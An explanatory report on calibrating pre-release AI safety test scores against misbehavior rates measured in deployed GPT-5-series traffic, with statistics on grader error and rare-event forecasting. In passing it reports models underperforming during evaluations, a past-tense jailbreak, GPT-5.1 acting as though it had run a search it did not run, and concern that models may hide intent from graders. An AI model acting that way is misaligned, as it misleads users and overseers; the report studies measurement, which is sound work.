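# Calibrating Pre-Deployment AI Evaluations to Observed Deployment Outcomes

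## Test scores, deployment outcomes and what it means to calibrate one to the other

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI model before releasing it. In safety testing, it usually consists of a set of prompts, the model's answers, and a grader (a person or a second model) that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The score is the share of unacceptable answers. After release, the developer can grade a sample of real conversations in much the same way and count the unacceptable answers. Calibrating the evaluation means using these counts to turn scores into forecasts. The developer compares the rate it expected with the rate it found, corrects the conversion from score to rate, and applies the corrected conversion to the next model.

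In this report, an evaluation proxy is a score from before release that stands in for an outcome in real use. A deployment outcome is what the developer observes after release, such as the number of misbehaviors per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies from the model). Calibration means fitting or correcting the proxy so that its forecasts agree with deployment outcomes.

Machine learning researchers more often use "calibration" to mean that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration to deployment outcomes is instead a property of the developer's forecasts about the model. A model could be very overconfident about trivia even though its developer accurately forecasts its rate of abusive replies.

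### Why a test score is not yet a forecast

OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models in November 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, reports that the Thinking version gave unsafe answers 29.4% of the time on a set of difficult prompts about harassment. In a filtered sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the same model produced harassment in 70.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns, or about 0.07%. The test figure is about 418 times the traffic figure.

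Neither number is a mistake. In the system card for GPT-5.4 (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests), OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, and it gave the same warning in GPT-5.1's card. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly because, it explains, its older, easier tests had become relatively saturated, which left little room to measure further progress. A hard test is good for ranking models and exposing weaknesses, but its prompts are not a representative sample of what users type.

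The arithmetic of the gap is simple. Suppose real traffic divides into kinds of conversation, and let $w_k$ be the share of turns of kind $k$ and $f_k$ the model's failure rate on that kind. The deployment rate is then

$$r = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

A hard-prompt test estimates one of the $f_k$ and none of the $w_k$. If prompts as hard as OpenAI's made up 0.24% of turns, and the model never produced harassment anywhere else, a failure rate of 29.4% on them would yield the observed 70.4 per 100,000. But other explanations fit the published figures equally well. For example, hard prompts might make up only 0.1% of turns and account for 29.4 of the 70.4, while the other 41.0 come from ordinary conversations that the test leaves out.

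The effect of improving a model depends on which story is true. If the next model fails half as often on the hard prompts and as often as before on everything else, the deployment rate drops from 70.4 to 35.2 if hard prompts cause all the harassment, but only to 55.7 if the other story is true. A developer who knew only the two published numbers would make the same forecast in both cases and would be badly wrong in at least one. This is structural error, which varies with the model, the context or the conditions because the proxy responds to different causes than the outcome does.

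*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the conditions under which a score estimates performance on new cases. The test data must be independent of the models under test, they must be random draws from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. The paper covers predictive benchmarks, where each test item has a correct label, but the conditions apply here too. OpenAI's hard prompts are not random draws from ChatGPT traffic. They are also not fully independent of the models, since OpenAI chose them because earlier models had failed on them, and a successor with different weaknesses could look better on them than it is. Adding more prompts of the same sort would make the 29.4% more precise but no closer to a deployment rate.

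One solution is to test on prompts that resemble real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts, and Williams and colleagues go further by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model. Another is to keep the hard test and use past releases to learn how its scores relate to what happened after deployment. Both approaches need the same check against deployment outcomes.

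### The evaluation gap

The difficulty extends beyond OpenAI and harassment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It gives several reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are supposed to. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, and in experiments some models have underperformed during evaluations. Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to behavior in use. Tests also cannot anticipate every failure. For example, researchers found that they could get past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

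Calibration can correct test scores that have a stable relation to outcomes, however large the gap between them and whichever direction it runs. Bengio and colleagues mostly describe tests that make systems look more useful than they prove to be, whereas the harassment prompts make GPT-5.1 look hundreds of times worse than it is in ordinary use. A known factor would correct either error. Calibration cannot help with a failure that nobody wrote a test for, because there is no score to correct.

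Calibration is harder when test scores have no stable relation to deployment outcomes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. Any formula that uses only the score must produce nearly the same forecast for both kinds of model, however it is fitted. The developer would need a different proxy or an additional one.

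### Four levels of agreement

Medical statisticians have defined more precisely what "agree" can mean. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four levels of agreement between predicted risks and observed events: mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. The paper is about models that give each patient a probability of disease, but an earlier conference abstract, *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015), notes that the ideas generalize to other types of outcome.

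An invented deployment illustrates the levels. Conversations are short or long, and the model either uses tools, such as a web browser, or does not. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of traffic. All entries are misbehaviors per 100,000 turns, and the counts are large enough to ignore chance. The four right-hand columns show rival forecasts, each labeled with the highest level it reaches.

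| Kind of conversation | Observed | Mean | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no tools | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Long, no tools | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Short, with tools | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Long, with tools | 90 | 130 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Calibration slope | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast equal the average outcome. The forecast in the "Mean" column meets this requirement, although it is three times too low for conversations without tools and far too high for long ones with tools. An offset correction, which adds one constant to every forecast or multiplies every forecast by one constant, can achieve mean calibration but does not guarantee anything beyond it. If the developer had started with forecasts of 5, 5, 25 and 65, doubling them would have produced the "Mean"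 column.

Weak calibration adds a condition on the slope. The calibration slope is the change in the outcome for each unit of change in the forecast, and it should be 1. In the "Mean" column the forecasts run from 10 to 130 while the outcomes run only from 30 to 90, which gives a slope of 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, high ones too high and low ones too low, and Van Calster and colleagues describe this as the usual sign of a model fitted too closely to its original data. (They compute the slope on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. The table uses plain rates because they are easier to read. For rare events, adding a constant on the log-odds scale comes to nearly the same thing as multiplying the rate, which is why "offset" covers both operations.)

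Correcting the slope by halving each forecast's distance from 50 makes the "Mean" column match every observed rate. This works only in the special case where every part of the forecast is exaggerated to the same degree. The "Weak" column is more typical. Its forecasts always add 20 misbehaviors for length and 40 for tools, but in the observed rates, length makes no difference without tools and a large difference with them. All four forecasts are off by 10, and no straight-line correction can improve them because their average and slope are already right.

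Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "calibration": among all turns given the same forecast, the observed rate should equal that forecast. In the "Moderate" column, two kinds of conversation have a forecast of 40, and their observed rates of 30 and 50 average 40. Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for this level. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated forecast are never worse than treating everyone or treating no one, by a standard measure that weighs the benefit of true alarms against the harm of false ones. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this. Moderate calibration is still less demanding than it sounds, because a forecast of 50 for every conversation would also meet the definition, though it wouldn't help anyone tell which conversations are more likely to go wrong.

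Strong calibration requires the forecast to match the true rate for every combination of the characteristics it uses, here length and tool use. The difference from moderate calibration may not show until conditions change. Suppose that after the next release, short conversations with tools replace all the long ones without tools, and the model behaves as before within each kind of conversation. The true rate and the average "Strong" forecast both rise to 55, while the average "Moderate" forecast stays at 50.

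Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian. It requires a forecasting model that is correct in every detail, and checking it takes a great deal of data. In their simulations, patients had four characteristics that could combine in 81 ways. Building the model on 10,000 patients and checking it on another 10,000 was not enough for the observed rate in each combination to match its predicted risk, but using ten million patients for each step was. They suggest at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a graph of moderate calibration, and at least 100 of each for slope and offset. At GPT-5.1's harassment rate, finding 200 events for that one type of misbehavior would require grading about 284,000 turns.

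The rows of such a table could also be types of misbehavior or successive models, instead of kinds of conversation. A forecast may do well with one choice of rows and badly with another. A developer with millions of conversations from one model has plenty of data on the mix of conversations but only one data point for comparing models.

Even strong calibration applies to groups of similar cases. In the table, 90 of every 100,000 turns in long conversations with tools go wrong, and the forecast is the same for all 100,000. The group may also contain subgroups with different rates. If the rate were 60 for English speakers and 120 for an equal number of others, the "Strong" column would still count as strongly calibrated, because calibration is relative to the characteristics the forecast uses, and language is not one of them. The remaining discrepancy for a single user, task or conversation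 is individual-level error, which can be large even when the average error is zero.

### The sequence of steps

In practice, calibration is a loop. The developer measures the proxy on a candidate model, converts the score into a forecast, and releases the model. The developer then counts the outcomes, compares them with the forecast, corrects the conversion, and applies it to the next model.

The harassment figures allow one turn of the loop. GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, failed on 24.1% of the hard prompts and produced harassment in 32.0 of every 100,000 turns in use. With no earlier release to go by, a developer would have had little basis for guessing the second number from the first. Once both are known, the simplest correction is a single multiplier: 32.0 divided by 24,100 (the test rate per 100,000 prompts), or about 0.0013. Applied to GPT-5.1's 29.4%, it yields a forecast of 39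 per 100,000. The observed rate was 70.4, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.8. That is a vast improvement on reading 29.4% as a deployment rate. It is also a poor forecast of the change, since the test score rose by about a fifth and the deployment rate more than doubled. (This is arithmetic on published figures; OpenAI did not make this forecast.)

The comparison is meaningful only if the grading method stays the same. Williams and colleagues therefore fix the grader's instructions before release and run the same grader on real traffic afterwards. They also recomputed GPT-5's scores on the hard prompts, because the graders had changed since that model's original system card. Otherwise, part of the apparent change between models would have come from the change in graders.

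The loop can test forecasts only for models that the developer released, so a forecast alarming enough to stop a release is never checked against outcomes. The loop also relies on counts from private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see this kind of evidence, so the developer has to collect the data that would show its own forecasts wrong.

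## Counting outcomes after release

To check a forecast of misbehavior, a developer needs to know how often the model misbehaved after release. A model like ChatGPT has too many conversations for people to read them all, so the developer estimates the rate from a sample, usually with a grader that makes mistakes. Errors in the estimate carry over into any forecasts calibrated to it.

### From traffic to a rate

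The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations, removes anything that identifies the user, runs a grader with fixed instructions over the sample, and divides the number of flagged turns by the number graded. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after release. They had about 200,000 for each of the three earlier models. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the team used the data. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the last assistant turn of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment, fabricated facts, and falsely telling the user that it is working in the background.

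A rate $r$ measured over $n$ turns has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$ from chance alone. In a sample of 700,000 turns, GPT-5.4's harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 corresponds to about 444 flagged turns and has a standard error of 3.0. Its self-harm rate of 3.7 corresponds to about 26 flagged turns and has a standard error of 0.7. Two standard errors on each side give a 95% interval of roughly 57 to 69 for harassment and 2.2 to 5.2 for self-harm. The formula assumes that turns are independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if a few users each produced dozens of abusive conversations.

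The main counts leave out a lot of traffic:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
- the API, through which other businesses build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which the team's software could not process
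- every version of the models except Thinking.

The published rate covers only people who chat with a Thinking model in the consumer product, attach no files and share their data. It excludes, for example, a lawyer who uploads a contract and a customer-service bot that runs on the API. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the missing traffic is better or worse. If that traffic made up half of all turns and had twice the harassment rate, the overall rate would be one and a half times the published one, and a forecast that matched the published rate exactly would be too low for the whole service.

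Uniform sampling is also wasteful for rare events, because nearly every graded turn is harmless. Content platforms have the same problem with posts that break their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year and estimates what share of users' views went to violating content. The system samples risky and widely seen items more heavily, has a language model label them, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

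Suppose a lightweight filter marks 10,000 of a million turns as suspicious. The developer grades all of these and a random 1% of the other 990,000, and finds 60 misbehaviors among the suspicious turns and one in the random sample. Each turn in the random sample has a weight of 100, so the estimate is 160 misbehaviors, or 16 per 100,000 turns, from grading 19,900 turns instead of a million. The method is unbiased, but 100 of the 160 come from a single finding, and a second finding in the random sample would have raised the estimate to 260.

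### When the grader is wrong

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviors that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it lets pass. The observed rate mixes real misbehaviors that the grader caught with harmless turns that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

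$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They count correct answers instead of misbehaviors, but the algebra is the same.

Among 100,000 turns with 10 real misbehaviors, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.9998 would catch 8 of them. It would also flag 0.02% of the 99,990 harmless turns, so about 20 of its 28 flags would be false alarms. If it then flagged 35 of the next model's 100,000 turns, correcting for these error rates would give about 19 real misbehaviors, compared with 10 for the first model. Misbehavior would have nearly doubled, while the number of flags rose by only a quarter.

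The same thing happens when a developer scores a forecast. Using the same fixed grader before and after release means that false alarms add the same amount to both the forecast and the realized rate, which pulls their ratio toward 1. If this grader produces a forecast of 28 and a realized rate of 35, the multiplicative error appears to be 1.25x when it is really 1.9x. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and the production rates they publish are raw frequencies.

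The floor in their data can't be larger than the reading. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means that the self-harm grader's specificity is at least about 0.99996, give or take sampling error, which is far higher than the invented grader's. The harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 by itself allows a much larger floor. Missed cases lower the reading. Lee and colleagues show that raw readings are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the invented grader, the two errors cancel when the true rate is about 100 per 100,000.

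The correction needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from turns that people have labeled. When misbehavior is rare, specificity takes far more labeled turns to estimate well, because a small error in it changes the result a lot. If specificity were 0.9999 instead of 0.9998, the reading of 28 per 100,000 would correspond to a true rate of 22.5 instead of 10. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 18 per 100,000 if the invented grader is checked on 10,000 harmless turns, which is larger than the true rate of 10. Checking it on a million harmless turns would reduce the standard error to 1.8. A hundred real misbehaviors are more than enough to estimate sensitivity.

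It takes less work to have people check every flagged turn. In the example, they would check 28 turns per 100,000 and confirm 8, and dividing 8 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.80 gives the correct count of 10. The developer no longer needs to know the grader's specificity, but still has to find out what fraction of real cases it misses.

A correction that works well for one model may not work for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions. He measured grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models here could produce a confident estimate that the better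 model was worse.

So fixed instructions do not guarantee fixed error rates. Suppose the new model misbehaves more subtly and the invented grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The true rate could then rise from 10 to 13.3 per 100,000 while the measured rate stayed at 28. Williams and colleagues note that their graders often need the model's written reasoning to recognize deception, and worry that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

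### Correcting the average with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data in general, does without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the grader's average error on a small sample and subtracts it. The grader labels $N$ turns. People also label a separate, smaller random sample of $n$ turns. If $f$ is the grader's label and $y$ the human one (1 for misbehavior, 0 for none), the estimate is

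$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr).$$

Suppose a grader flags 6% of 100,000 turns. On another 1,000 turns, which people also label, the grader flags 65 and the people flag 50. The grader raises 20 false alarms and misses 5 real cases, so it overstates the rate by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6% gives a corrected rate of 4.5%. Its standard error is about 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the 1,000 human labels alone. The standard error is smaller because the grader and the people disagree on only 25 turns, so the grader's average error can be estimated more precisely than the rate itself.

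This advantage can disappear when misbehavior is rare. In the earlier example, the grader makes 22 mistakes per 100,000 turns (20 false alarms and 2 misses), but only 10 of those turns contain real misbehavior. With 10,000 human labels, the standard error is about 10 per 100,000 if the developer ignores the grader and about 15 with the formula above. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) gives the grader's labels an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased grader, and that a well-chosen weight never does worse than human labels alone. Here the best weight is about 0.29, which gives a standard error of 8.8 per 100,000. This is still nearly as large as the misbehavior rate, because 10,000 random turns contain only one real misbehavior on average.

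The basic method assumes that the human-labeled turns come from the same distribution as the rest, so a developer can't measure the grader's error on last year's traffic and apply it to this year's. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the correction by sensitivity and specificity, which remains valid when the mix of turns changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that those rates can easily change between models. In his simulations the weighted method performed better because it uses fresh labels for each model. For a developer who calibrates across releases, collecting new human labels each time looks like the safer choice.

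### Correcting a count without true labels

All of this requires somebody who can say what the right label is. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, propose a method for cases where nobody can. Their main example is disaster damage. US counties report their losses, but some report them less accurately than others. Satellite images of changed land cover don't reveal the dollar amount, but the county's paperwork doesn't influence them either. (These "proxies" are second measurements of the outcome, not evaluation proxies.)

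The method models reported losses as $Y_{\text{obs}} = Y_{\text{true}} + \alpha A$, where $A$ is 1 if reporting is biased and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bias. A neural network uses satellite data and background data such as income and population to summarize what physically happened in each county. A second network uses the reported losses that this summary doesn't explain to assign each county a bias score. The method then matches high-scoring counties to low-scoring ones with similar physical damage and estimates $\alpha$ as the average difference in their reported losses.

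The method rests on strong assumptions. The bias must not affect the proxies, and it must add the same amount, in a known direction, wherever it occurs. There must also be biased and unbiased cases with similar true outcomes to match. Even when Vishnubhatla and colleagues added an artificial bias of 10 to data from two real trials, the method recovered only 6.5 to 7.8. In the job training trial, a simpler baseline that used only background facts gave a closer estimate of 12.0.

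The paper does not test the method on AI traffic, where a suitable proxy would be hard to find. A fabricated fact that is convincing enough to get past the grader will probably get past the user too. User complaints, an obvious candidate for the proxy, would therefore be missing for the same errors as the grader's flags, which violates the method's most important assumption.

### The smallest rate an audit can find

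A grader only counts misbehaviors that someone has written instructions for. To look for new kinds, Williams and colleagues run an automated audit over the sampled conversations, and they calculated how common a new kind has to be for the audit to find it reliably. They assume that the audit catches anything that occurs at least 10 times in the sample and that there are at most 10 new kinds. They accept a 5% chance of missing one or more of them. The chance of missing at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so each kind gets a budget of 0.5%. The detection limit $\theta_\star$ is the smallest rate for which

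$$\Pr\bigl[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta_\star) < 10\bigr] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005.$$

With a large sample and a tiny rate, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, $N\theta_\star$. An expected number of 10 is too low, because the sample would contain fewer than 10 occurrences about 46% of the time. At 20, the probability falls to 0.5%. With $N$ at about 700,000, the limit is $20/700{,}000$, or about 0.0029% (one conversation in 35,000). In a service that handles 100 million turns a day, a new misbehavior just below the limit could occur nearly 2,900 times a day, and the audit would not be guaranteed to find it.

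It is generous to assume that the audit never misses a behavior with more than 10 occurrences. If it recognized only half of the occurrences and still needed to recognize 10, the limit would double to 0.0057%. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from one relatively common behavior. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search.

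### Failures too rare to count

Doubling the sample only halves the limit. To reach a limit of one in ten million by the same rule, a developer would have to audit 200 million conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that use the model's probabilities instead of waiting for failures to occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. A question that gets a refusal on one try may get dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. They estimate this probability for every query in a small test set and study how the largest values grow as the set gets bigger. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$ they expect a power law,

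$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In an invented case, the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many queries have cut the exponent from 6 to 4, by a third. Cutting it by a third again gives $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000, and once more gives 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

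Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts this accurate are useful for anticipating problems but give only a rough estimate of the rate. Another model wrote the misuse queries, which asked for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and the small and large sets came from the same source. The larger set was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller. Real users change their questions over time, and a consumer service handles far more of them than these tests covered.

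In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this with weights, much like the weighted samples of platform content. They weight each harmful answer sampled from the altered model by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model would give a certain harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered model gives it once in 50. A thousand samples from the altered model then contain about 20 such answers, each with a weight of 0.00005. Adding these weights and dividing by a thousand gives the original rate of one in a million.

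On small open models, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will keep answering harmlessly. When Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 tries per request, the model had given a harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outsiders don't.

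It also needs a grader that almost never flags harmless answers. A harmless answer is usually about as likely under the original model as under the altered one, so its weight is near 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer in a thousand samples, the estimate rises by about 0.001, a thousand times the true value in the example.

Checking such forecasts is harder than making them. Angell and colleagues compare theirs with 10,000 brute-force samples per query, but a failure that turns up 10 times in 10,000 could have a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Many rarer failures never turn up, and the researchers excluded queries with a brute-force estimate of zero from the comparison. One of their estimates for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. Rewording the request raised the estimate to 1.5 in a thousand, so a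 forecast for real traffic also depends on knowing how users will phrase their requests. Live traffic is no easier to check against, because a grader with a specificity of 0.9998 would produce about 2,000 false alarms for every real case of a failure that occurs once in ten million turns.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Since only released models have outcomes, the way a developer chooses what to release can distort the record. If a developer withholds every model with a forecast above 50 per 100,000 and considers nothing else, past releases still show fairly what happens below 50. But developers also have other information, such as reports from expert testers. If they release a model with a high forecast only when the testers are reassuring, the released models will tend to behave better than is typical for that forecast. A relation fitted to them will then be too optimistic about high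 forecasts, where errors do the most harm. Fixes made just before release have a similar effect, because the released model differs from the one the forecast was based on.

Even for released models, developers count replies that break a rule. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the graders flagged fabricated facts 87 times as often as unsafe help with self-harm, so a total across categories would mostly measure fabricated facts, the less dangerous of the two. A recipe for a toxic gas counts once whether or not the user follows it. To estimate harm from flagged replies, a developer would have to know whether the user believed the reply, acted on it, and could have found the same information elsewhere.

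## Fitting past test scores to past deployment rates

A developer that has released several models has a test score and a deployment rate for each. The most direct way to calibrate the test is to fit a line through these pairs and use it to predict the new model's rate from its score. The multiplier that turned GPT-5's harassment score into a forecast for GPT-5.1 came from a single pair, so using it required assuming that the rate rises in proportion to the score. With more pairs, the developer can estimate how much the rate changes with the score.

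Williams and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.4 as an alternative to their own method of replaying real conversations. They fitted a separate line for each of nine kinds of disallowed content, relating the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's hard prompts to those models' deployment rates.

### The fitted line

The line relates the logarithm of the rate to the logarithm of the score:

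$$\log(\text{rate}) = a \log(\text{score}) + b.$$

Least squares chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the observed log rates and the line. If $x_i$ is the log score of past model $i$, $y_i$ its log rate, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, the solution is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}, \qquad b = \bar y - a \bar x.$$

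On a log scale, a forecast of 10 when the truth is 20 is as bad as a forecast of 100 when the truth is 200, which suits rates that differ widely between categories. The slope $a$ also has a simple meaning, because doubling the score multiplies the forecast by $2^a$. With a slope of 1 the forecast doubles, with 0.5 it rises by 41%, and with 0 it stays the same. (This slope is different from the calibration slope, which compares outcomes with forecasts. On the data used for the fit, least squares makes the calibration slope 1 automatically, so only a new release can show that it is wrong.)

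A count of zero needs special treatment, since zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore replace $K$ cases out of $N$ with

$$\frac{K + \tfrac12}{N + 1},$$

a method known as Jeffreys smoothing. It amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. This hardly matters for large counts: 444 flagged turns in 700,000 become 63.5 per 100,000 instead of 63.4. For a count of zero, the added half is the whole numerator, and the result depends only on the sample size. No unsafe answers to 100 prompts becomes a score of 0.5%, and none to 1,000 prompts becomes 0.05%.

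### Hate: a nearly flat line

GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the hard prompts about hate and produced hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns in deployment. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% and had a deployment rate of 38.0 per 100,000, and GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% and had a rate of 17.8. A least-squares line fitted to the logs of these scores and rates has a slope of about 0.16. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts, so the line forecasts a rate of about 19 per 100,000, or 18.6 with the exact smoothed counts that Williams and colleagues used. The actual rate was 39.0, which is 2.1 times the forecast.

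With a slope of 0.16, doubling the score raises the forecast by only 12%. The slope is small because higher scores did not consistently go with higher deployment rates across the three past models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had fairly similar scores, but GPT-5.1's deployment rate was more than three times GPT-5's. GPT-5.2 failed on far fewer hard prompts than GPT-5 but had a higher deployment rate.

Fitting a line with two parameters to three points also leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far outcomes scatter around the line. The standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about −6.6 to 7.0, and the corresponding interval for GPT-5.4's rate runs from about one turn in a billion to every turn. Even a 50% interval for the rate would run from 7 to 50 per 100,000. The realized rate of 39.0 falls within both intervals for the rate, but the 95% interval is so wide that almost any other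 result would have fallen within it too.

### Non-violent wrongdoing: a score of zero

For help with non-violent crimes, the three past test scores were 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7%, and the corresponding deployment rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. The slope is steeper, at about 0.80. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to these prompts, and the fit forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher.

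The forecast extrapolates far beyond the past scores. It implies a smoothed score of about 0.16%, which is what zero failures on roughly 320 prompts would give. That is nearly 50 times lower than the lowest past score, while the highest past score was only about twice the lowest. The data don't show whether the line continues that far, and it can't if ordinary conversations also cause some of the misbehavior, because the deployment rate would then level off above zero.

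The forecast also depends heavily on test size. With the same fitted line, the forecast would have been 1.8 per 100,000 after zero failures on 100 prompts and 0.3 after zero failures on 1,000 prompts. One unsafe answer among 320 would have raised the forecast from 0.7 to 1.7.

The forecasts and realized rates below are those of Williams and colleagues, per 100,000 turns. The slopes are recomputations from their rounded figures.

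| Category | Slope | GPT-5.4's score | Forecast | Realized | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.40 | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1x |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2x |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3x |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5x |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9x |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0x |
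| Hate | 0.16 | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1x |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16x |
| Extremism | – | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 | over 30x |

Two of the slopes are negative, so a worse test score leads to a lower forecast. For sexual content, GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so its forecast deployment rate was well below GPT-5.2's rate of 88.7, but its actual rate was higher than GPT-5.2's.

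The extremism forecast is even stranger, because all four models scored zero. If they had all been graded on the same number of prompts, their smoothed scores would be identical, and every line through the average past rate at that score, about 0.5 per 100,000, would fit equally well. But the forecast was 0.1, so the smoothed scores must have differed. Since no model gave an unsafe answer, only a difference in the number of graded prompts could explain this.

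Williams and colleagues found an error in their original calculation after seeing GPT-5.4's outcomes, so none of these forecasts was blind. The corrected version, shown here, did better than the one they had registered.

### Whether the score predicts anything

The formula for the fitted line can be rearranged to show what happens when a score is uninformative:

$$\log(\text{forecast}) = \bar y + a\,(x_{\text{new}} - \bar x).$$

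If scores and rates are unrelated, $a$ should be close to zero, and the forecast will be close to $\bar y$ whatever the new model scored. Converted back from logarithms, $\bar y$ is the geometric mean of the past rates, which for hate is 19.8 per 100,000. The published forecast for GPT-5.4 was 18.6, so the developer could have made nearly the same forecast without running the test.

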